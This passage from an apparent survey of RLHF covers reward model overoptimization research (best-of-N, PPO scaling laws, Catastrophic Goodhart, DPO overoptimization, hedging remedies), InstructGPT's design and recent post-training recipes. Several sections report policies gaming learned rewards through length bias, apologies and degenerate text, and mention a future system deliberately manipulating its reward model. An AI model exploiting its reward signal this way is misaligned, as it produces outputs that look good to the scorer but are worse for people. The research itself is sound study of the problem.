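Best-of-N quickly becomes impractical at larger distances, because reaching 18 nats, the distance of the smaller final policy, would take about 180 million samples per post. The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is never larger than N, so best-of-512 cannot make any summary more than 512 times as probable as it was under the supervised model. It is therefore limited to picking summaries that the supervised model happens to write, including ones the reward model overrates, and cannot develop a new style as the policy at 250 nats did.

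The researchers tried values of N up to 2,048 with ROUGE and with three reward models. Labelers' preference for the ROUGE-optimized summaries peaked sooner and substantially lower than with any of the reward models. ROUGE, the field's standard metric, can therefore be overoptimized too, and it withstood less optimization than the learned rewards.

PPO had to move further from the supervised model than best-of-N did to reach the same average reward, and its summaries were no better. The same KL divergence from the supervised model can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

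### A reward model in place of people

Each point on the 2020 curve required many human comparisons, which made it too expensive to study how the curve changes with the size of the reward model or the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

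They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The policy was trained to raise the proxy score, so the gold score was used to check whether its responses had improved. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

The gold score rose and then fell, as labelers' preference had in 2020. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fit the results:

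$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly optimization helps, and $\beta$ measures how much the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. Setting the slope to zero gives the position of each peak.

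| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the gold score | $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Return to the starting score | At 4 times the peak's KL | At about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at the origin, so it cannot be right very close to the initial policy. However, the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse.

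At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had gained less and lost less than best-of-N. Best-of-N searches close to the initial policy, while each PPO update starts from the previous policy, so without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of this change in the policy doesn't affect the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, which agrees with the 2020 comparison. Reinforcement learning eventually reached a somewhat higher gold score.

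### The effect of size and data

Larger proxies produced higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by reducing $\beta$.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the pattern was less neat. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, and four passes over the same data lowered it only to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

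The policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, even though a stronger policy could be better at finding a reward model's errors. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher score. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a future system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model might not follow the same curves.

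### Why the true score falls

Random noise in the reward model would not by itself produce a peak. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for a high true score and for high noise. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

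Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to systematic errors outside the training data. Their example is a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. This may stop being true at lengths the model never saw, but the score it gives keeps rising. The length bias of the 2020 reward models is an error of this kind.

This account also gives a reason to collect new labels between training runs. If a team splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gold score of

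$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With four rounds, that is about $1.4\,\beta d$. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. It also cannot hold for an unlimited number of very short rounds.

The gold model is a stand-in for people, and it can be wrong. One published example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-N chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples it chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000 samples it chose a wrong answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above its score for the sponge. Scores for single questions are much noisier than the averages. The setup also leaves out mistakes by the labelers, such as the preference for copying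 in 2019, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition.

### What the KL penalty does about it

Ziegler and colleagues, and later Stiennon and colleagues, had argued that the KL penalty keeps a policy within the range where its reward model is still valid. Gao and colleagues tested this by training policies with different penalties. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than those trained without one but about the same gold score, so the gap between the two scores was larger.

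In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy was optimized, but did not help the policy avoid the reward model's errors along the way.

That limit can still be useful. In the 2020 sweep, the strength of the penalty determined whether the model wrote better summaries or "pls halp". A long run without a penalty may go well past the peak before anybody checks the outputs. This may be why the penalty helped whenever a model supplied the reward in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, which compared policies at the end of training rather than at equal KL divergence. But a team that relies on the penalty still has to choose a coefficient, and somebody has to judge the outputs to find the peak, because the reward model's score does not show where it is.

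Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's small steps also restrained the policy somewhat, even in their runs without a KL penalty.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. They find that whether a penalty for moving away from the reference model can work in principle depends on how common very large errors are. If the distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

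Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time, and otherwise writes a text with a reward of 1,000. This raises its average reward by about 1. If the reference model writes such texts once in a million samples, the policy's KL divergence from it is less than 0.01 nats. If their probability is $e^{-1000}$, as it might be when the reward distribution has a light tail, the divergence is about 1 nat. In the first case, the policy can gain a large reward from the reward model's errors while barely diverging from the reference model, and its outputs are on average no better than before.

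By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They examined two open reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. A search for extreme inputs found only small gains in reward, for texts that a language model would almost never write. But real errors are probably not independent of quality, since a reward model that favors length makes larger errors on longer texts. The proof therefore does not rule out the moderate overoptimization seen in 2020 and 2022.

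### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. But in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

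With a weak constraint, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it declined little or not at all. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well.

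The cause must be somewhat different, because training these policies doesn't involve searching for high-scoring text. Rafailov and colleagues point out that many different policies can fit the same comparisons, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the recorded summaries change. Some of these policies give more probability to poor summaries that are not in the data.

Length again contributed to overoptimization. Smaller models, and models with a tighter KL constraint, relied on length more. Correcting for length improved results at equal length but did not prevent overoptimization, so the policies must have exploited other features too. The researchers also could not detect the problem from the usual training statistics. For models of a given size, accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries.

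### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model assumes that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in quality is at most

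$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

The reasoning resembles that for best-of-N. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, so even perfect use of the labels can at most identify the best relevant response among them. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average, and selecting it produces a KL divergence of about $\log n$ nats from the original distribution. The labels provide no information to guide optimization beyond that point, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

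For the 64,832 comparisons of 2020, the data term is at most about 12 nats, less than the final policies' KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats. This does not prove that those policies were overoptimized, because PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently than the bound allows.

To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. The peak gain in gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992, but the square root fit better for the two larger proxies when the labels were accurate. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

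If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%. The result applies to best-of-N and an idealized form of KL-regularized training. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to later work.

### Remedies

Much recent work concerns best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model has probably overrated the highest-scoring sample, and more so as N grows.

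Their main theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it proves something weaker. Under their assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This still makes N easier to tune, because any peak a search finds is the only one.

They propose to hedge by relying less on the top score. Soft best-of-N chooses among the samples at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random and closely approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. A procedure called HedgeTune searches for the setting where the true reward peaks, but it needs some examples with known true rewards.

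*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score, which penalizes unfamiliar responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the cautious version kept improving. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when more samples help and when they hurt. On datasets where they hurt, its method outperforms ordinary best-of-N with much less computation.

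*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests hedging in models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions to choose from. Soft selection brought only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

Other remedies change the training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's internal activations looked clearly different for overoptimized responses than for normal ones, so the proposed method feeds these activations to the reward model and keeps updating the reward model during training. Ackermann and colleagues found another possible warning sign when a language model graded mathematics answers: the policy's gradients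 grew sharply just as its real accuracy collapsed. Their method, gradient regularization, penalizes this growth.

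## What InstructGPT kept, changed and added

By the end of 2020, OpenAI had a method that worked for summaries and had measured how far it could optimize against a reward model before the summaries got worse. It then turned to a wide range of instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to carry out requests from OpenAI's customers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and wrote that their method followed the two earlier papers.

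| Design choice | 2019 | 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Prompts | Book excerpts, Reddit posts, news articles | Reddit posts | Customers' requests, plus some by labelers |
| Timing of labels | Live for the main summarizers; before policy training for the main story models | In batches | In batches |
| Labelers | Scale's freelancers | About 80 contractors, after training by OpenAI | About 40 contractors, after screening and training by OpenAI |
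| Policy's starting point | Usually a pretrained model | Supervised model | Supervised model |
| Reward model | Separate network, same size as the policy | Separate network, same size as the policy | Separate network, 6 billion parameters for every policy |
| Value function | Part of the policy's network | Separate network, starting from the reward model | Separate network, starting from the reward model |
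| Reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO | PPO |
| KL coefficient | 0.03 (Reddit), 0.1 (news), adaptive (stories) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Outputs during policy training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Pretraining data during policy training | No | No | Yes |

### What carried over

All three projects trained their reward models on choices between outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had found in tests on artificial tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores. InstructGPT's labelers rated each output from 1 to 7 before ranking the whole set, but the reward model learned only from the ranking.

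The supervised starting point, new for the main models of 2020, mattered even more for general instructions. When someone asked the largest GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories, which plausibly continued the prompt but didn't answer it. PPO can only reinforce what the policy already does sometimes, so it helps to start with a model that usually attempts the task.

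For this step, labelers wrote examples of good answers. The supervised models began to overfit after one pass through these examples, predicting unseen examples less well. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised baselines for 16 passes anyway, because the answers kept improving in both reward model scores and human ratings. The policies started from models trained for only two passes on the examples, along with some ordinary pretraining text.

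The KL coefficients in the table are not on one scale, so their steady decline doesn't necessarily mean that the penalty got weaker. In 2019 the researchers rescaled rewards to a variance of 1. In the later projects they only shifted the zero point, so a gap of one point always meant the same predicted chance of winning a comparison. The penalty also adds up over tokens, so it depends on length. If a policy drifts by 0.3 nats per token, a 48-token summary with a coefficient of 0.05 loses 0.72 points. With a coefficient of 0.02, an answer loses the same amount at 120 tokens, and InstructGPT could write about 1,000.

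Human raters scored InstructGPT highest when the coefficient was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2. Neither project after 2019 used the 2019 controller, which adjusted the coefficient during training to reach a target divergence.

InstructGPT did not return to live labeling either. The paper describes the loop of labeling and retraining that OpenAI had proposed in 2019, but most of the comparisons came from supervised policies and some from PPO policies. InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence that repeated rounds help, even though later descriptions of RLHF often present the loop as central.

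### Ranking four to nine outputs

In 2019, labelers picked the best of four samples. Showing four at once made better use of their reading time, but left the other three unranked. InstructGPT's labelers ranked all the outputs, with ties allowed.

A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The training set had 33,207 prompts, so it held about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties. The entire 2020 dataset had 64,832 pairs.

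These pairs are far from independent, because in a ranking of nine outputs without ties, the eight comparisons between neighbors determine the other 28. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into the dataset as separate training examples, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each output appeared in up to eight pairs scattered through the dataset, so one pass could update the network on the same text eight times.

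Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

Each output then contributes to only one update per pass. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model became much better at predicting choices it had not seen. This method also takes less compute, because the network scores each of the nine outputs once and the 36 differences are simple subtractions, whereas separate pairs would require 72 scores.

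Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight. If the loss were a plain sum over pairs, a prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as one with four.

### Sharing or separating the networks

PPO with a learned reward involves four roles: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value function. All four process the same text, which is a reason to let one network fill several roles.

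Ziegler and colleagues tried to use one network for both the policy and the reward model. They hoped this would save computation and let the reward model improve along with the policy, so that the policy could not exploit its weaknesses. Several attempts failed because the two tasks had such different amounts of data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on two million episodes. To keep predicting labelers' choices well throughout policy training, the network had to train on the same labels repeatedly, and it overfit them.

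They did let the value function share the policy's network. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared this arrangement with a separate value network and found that the separate network led to clearly higher rewards. It needed more memory, but it protected the policy from the value function's updates and could start as a copy of the reward model. Because the reward model already scores finished texts, the copy only has to learn what score an unfinished text is likely to reach.

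InstructGPT kept this design but no longer scaled the reward model and value function with the policy. Every policy, including the 175-billion-parameter one, used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a value function of the same size. A larger reward model could predict choices somewhat better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

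With a policy and a reference model of 175 billion parameters each, using two small networks instead of two more large ones reduced the total from 700 billion parameters to 362 billion. Using one reward model for all the policies also made it easier to see the effect of the policy's own size.

### Prompts from customers

The earlier projects drew their prompts from existing datasets, while InstructGPT's came mainly from people using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. OpenAI told these users that it might train on their prompts, removed personal information from the training prompts and took at most 200 from each user. It also avoided putting prompts from the same user in both the training and test sets.

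At first there were too few suitable prompts, because people rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3. Labelers wrote the first ones themselves. OpenAI trained early versions of InstructGPT on labelers' examples and offered these models in the Playground, where customers sent them the kind of instructions the project needed.

| Stage | Training prompts by labelers | Training prompts from customers |
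|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

According to the labelers, about 46% of the customers' requests were for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were for ideas. Only 4% were for summaries, the task on which OpenAI had developed the method.

To test whether this mixture mattered, the researchers also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, which customers seldom requested. The comparison favors InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. InstructGPT was also trained with human comparisons and PPO, so the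 gap does not measure the effect of the prompts alone. The supervised model, trained without either, is a fairer comparison, and it also did better than the FLAN and T0 models.

The prompts were so varied that labelers often had to guess what a customer wanted, since they could not ask. OpenAI screened applicants by testing whether they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, and whether they could write careful answers to delicate requests. As in 2020, the researchers worked closely with the labelers throughout the project.

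### Losses on benchmarks and the pretraining mix

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer models without such training. They reduced it by continuing to train on ordinary pretraining text during PPO. The full objective became

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

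Here $D$ is the pretraining data, $z$ is a text drawn from it and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. For each small batch, the program computed one gradient from PPO and another from pretraining text, multiplied the second by 27.8 and added them. It used eight pretraining texts for every policy output.

The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included some solved examples. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick which of several sentences best continues a passage.

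| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1 score) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining data to PPO recovered most of the losses in this test, but it recovered much less on DROP when the prompt had no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone 13.1 and PPO with pretraining data 15.2. The supervised model scored only 15.8, so supervised fine-tuning probably caused most of that loss before PPO began.

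Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to an earlier model, could replace the pretraining term. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed the pretraining term, measured divergence from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model, and raised the KL coefficient in steps up to 2.0, 100 times the default. Performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A pretraining term with a weight of 20 or more repaired the losses on both benchmarks and lowered the reward only slightly.

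The InstructGPT paper concludes that the pretraining data itself is needed. A likely reason is that the KL penalty is computed only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. It can keep those answers close to GPT-3's while the policy's behavior changes on text very different from most customers' requests, such as a French sentence to translate or an encyclopedia passage. The pretraining term trains the policy directly on a broad sample of text.

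The two terms also measure distance in opposite directions. Apart from a constant, the pretraining term equals $-\text{KL}(D, \pi)$, which penalizes the policy for giving a low probability to text that people wrote. The KL penalty, which is based on $\text{KL}(\pi, \rho)$, penalizes the policy for writing text to which the reference model gives a low probability. A policy that writes only a narrow range of safe answers can therefore keep the KL penalty small while still doing badly on the pretraining term.

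Mixing in pretraining text brings back its faults as well as its benefits. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, an automatic grader judged 55% of the smallest PPO model's answers true without the pretraining term and 30% with it, compared with 31% for the original GPT-3 of that size. For the largest model, the share fell only from 76% to 71%. Two of the benchmark's creators pointed out to OpenAI that these grades exaggerate how much PPO improved truthfulness, so the pretraining term may also have reduced truthfulness less than the grades suggest.

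### What InstructGPT achieved

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples of good answers, so GPT-3 had done worse partly because it did not treat the text as an instruction.

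InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3 models, on tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. Training the largest model with PPO took about 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

The supervised models also imitated answers written by paid labelers instead of Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, which allowed part of a comparison that had been too expensive in 2020. The largest InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. The comparison was unequal, however, because the supervised model had about 13,000 examples, some of them variations on a single instruction, while the reward model had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A larger set of written answers might have narrowed the gap.

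Pairs of labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's own researchers had agreed on summaries in 2020. That is a good result given the much wider range of tasks, though labelers still disagreed on more than a quarter of the choices.

Ziegler and colleagues had warned against judging a model with the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group from the same companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. In another test, the researchers divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of people in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6%, so they had mostly learned preferences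 that the labelers shared. Both tests used workers from the same sources, however, and OpenAI's customers might have chosen differently.

Instructions to labelers could still produce an unwanted habit, as they had with copying in 2019. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They also told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the evaluation used a somewhat different standard from the one the reward model had learned.

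### PPO and value networks in 2025 and 2026

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) calls PPO and its variants the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a variant, since GRPO drops PPO's value network but keeps its rule for limiting the size of each update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a turning point because training with it needs much less memory and still produces strong results in mathematics.

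GRPO assigns credit less precisely than PPO. Suppose a model samples four solutions to a problem and two are correct. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every token of a correct solution gets +1 and every token of a wrong one gets −1. If a wrong solution has forty good lines and one mistake, GRPO discourages every line equally. PPO uses a value network, which might estimate the chance of success at 60% before the mistake and 10% after it, so PPO would mainly discourage the line with the mistake.

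This difference grows with the length of the text. The MiniCPM RL Team, which trains small language models to write very long chains of reasoning, found that GRPO's group average gave too little information about individual tokens and left performance prone to decline late in training. The team's method, JustRL II, keeps GRPO's groups and adds a learned value function. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports that methods with value networks learn more from the same number of samples than methods without them.

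Several recent papers try to build a better value network:

- *TPPO* (2026) treats the value as the probability that the final answer will be correct, and has the network predict how much each new token changes the log odds. Adding up these changes gives the current estimate. The method did better than ordinary PPO in mathematics with Qwen3 models of two sizes.
- *Start Classifying* (2026) has the network choose among categories of value instead of predicting a single number. It also lists other common changes to PPO, such as training the value network before the policy starts to learn.
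- *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) returns to the old question of sharing. Its method, POISE, estimates the value with a small readout from the policy's internal activations, so it needs no second large network.

Training the value network in advance solves the problem of having no reward model to copy. OpenAI had a reward model in 2020, but there is none when a program checks the answers, so the value network has to start from something else. The PPO runs in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* start it from the policy.

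POISE had a higher overall average than PPO with both of the models in that paper, but results varied by subject. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, POISE scored 22.3 in logic against PPO's 13.5, while PPO was slightly ahead in programming. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, PPO was ahead in logic and POISE in programming. The readout can learn without changing the policy, which avoids the interference that a shared value function could cause in 2019. The experiments with POISE and JustRL II used fairly small models, so they do not show whether developers of the largest models have returned to value networks.

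### Reward models and human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, is now the main alternative to training with a learned reward model. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 as the first to use it successfully. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes a gradual shift from RLHF towards RLVR.

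The developers of the language model Mellum 2 trained it with a version of GRPO and without a reward model, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had a clear automatic check, so they did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This avoids overoptimizing a learned reward model, but it requires tasks with checkable answers, which the style and summarization tasks of 2019 and 2020 did not have.

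Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change through the technical reports of leading models.

| Model | Date | Main steps after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning, then rounds of sample selection and PPO with two reward models, for helpfulness and safety |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds in which a reward model selects samples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO |
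| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for reasoning, fine-tuning on selected samples, more reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialist models, combined into one |

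Meta kept a learned reward model for Llama 3 but stopped using PPO. It used the reward model only to filter samples, much like best-of-N in 2020, but then trained on the selected samples.

DeepSeek V4 combines specialist models using a method that Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 introduced in January 2026. Developers first train separate models for areas such as mathematics and programming, because training one model on everything eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. A new model then writes its own answers, and training reduces its KL divergence from the specialist in the relevant area, token by token. The formula is the 2019 KL penalty, which limited how far training could move a model from a reference model, but with the reward removed and a specialist in place of the reference model. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, Microsoft instead trained the final model on text that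 its specialists wrote and then applied more reinforcement learning.

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast episode about the survey, Lambert says that developers have replaced almost all the standard pieces of InstructGPT. As far as outsiders know, they no longer use many human-written examples. Reward models still exist, but they are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He thinks that some human comparisons probably remain and that synthetic data now plays a much larger part. This is an informed guess, since companies with closed models publish little about their training.

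Timbers adds that DPO has also begun to disappear from the leading recipes. Most developers now make preferences part of the reward during reinforcement learning, for example through a reward model. Learned rewards are therefore still used alongside the automatic checks.
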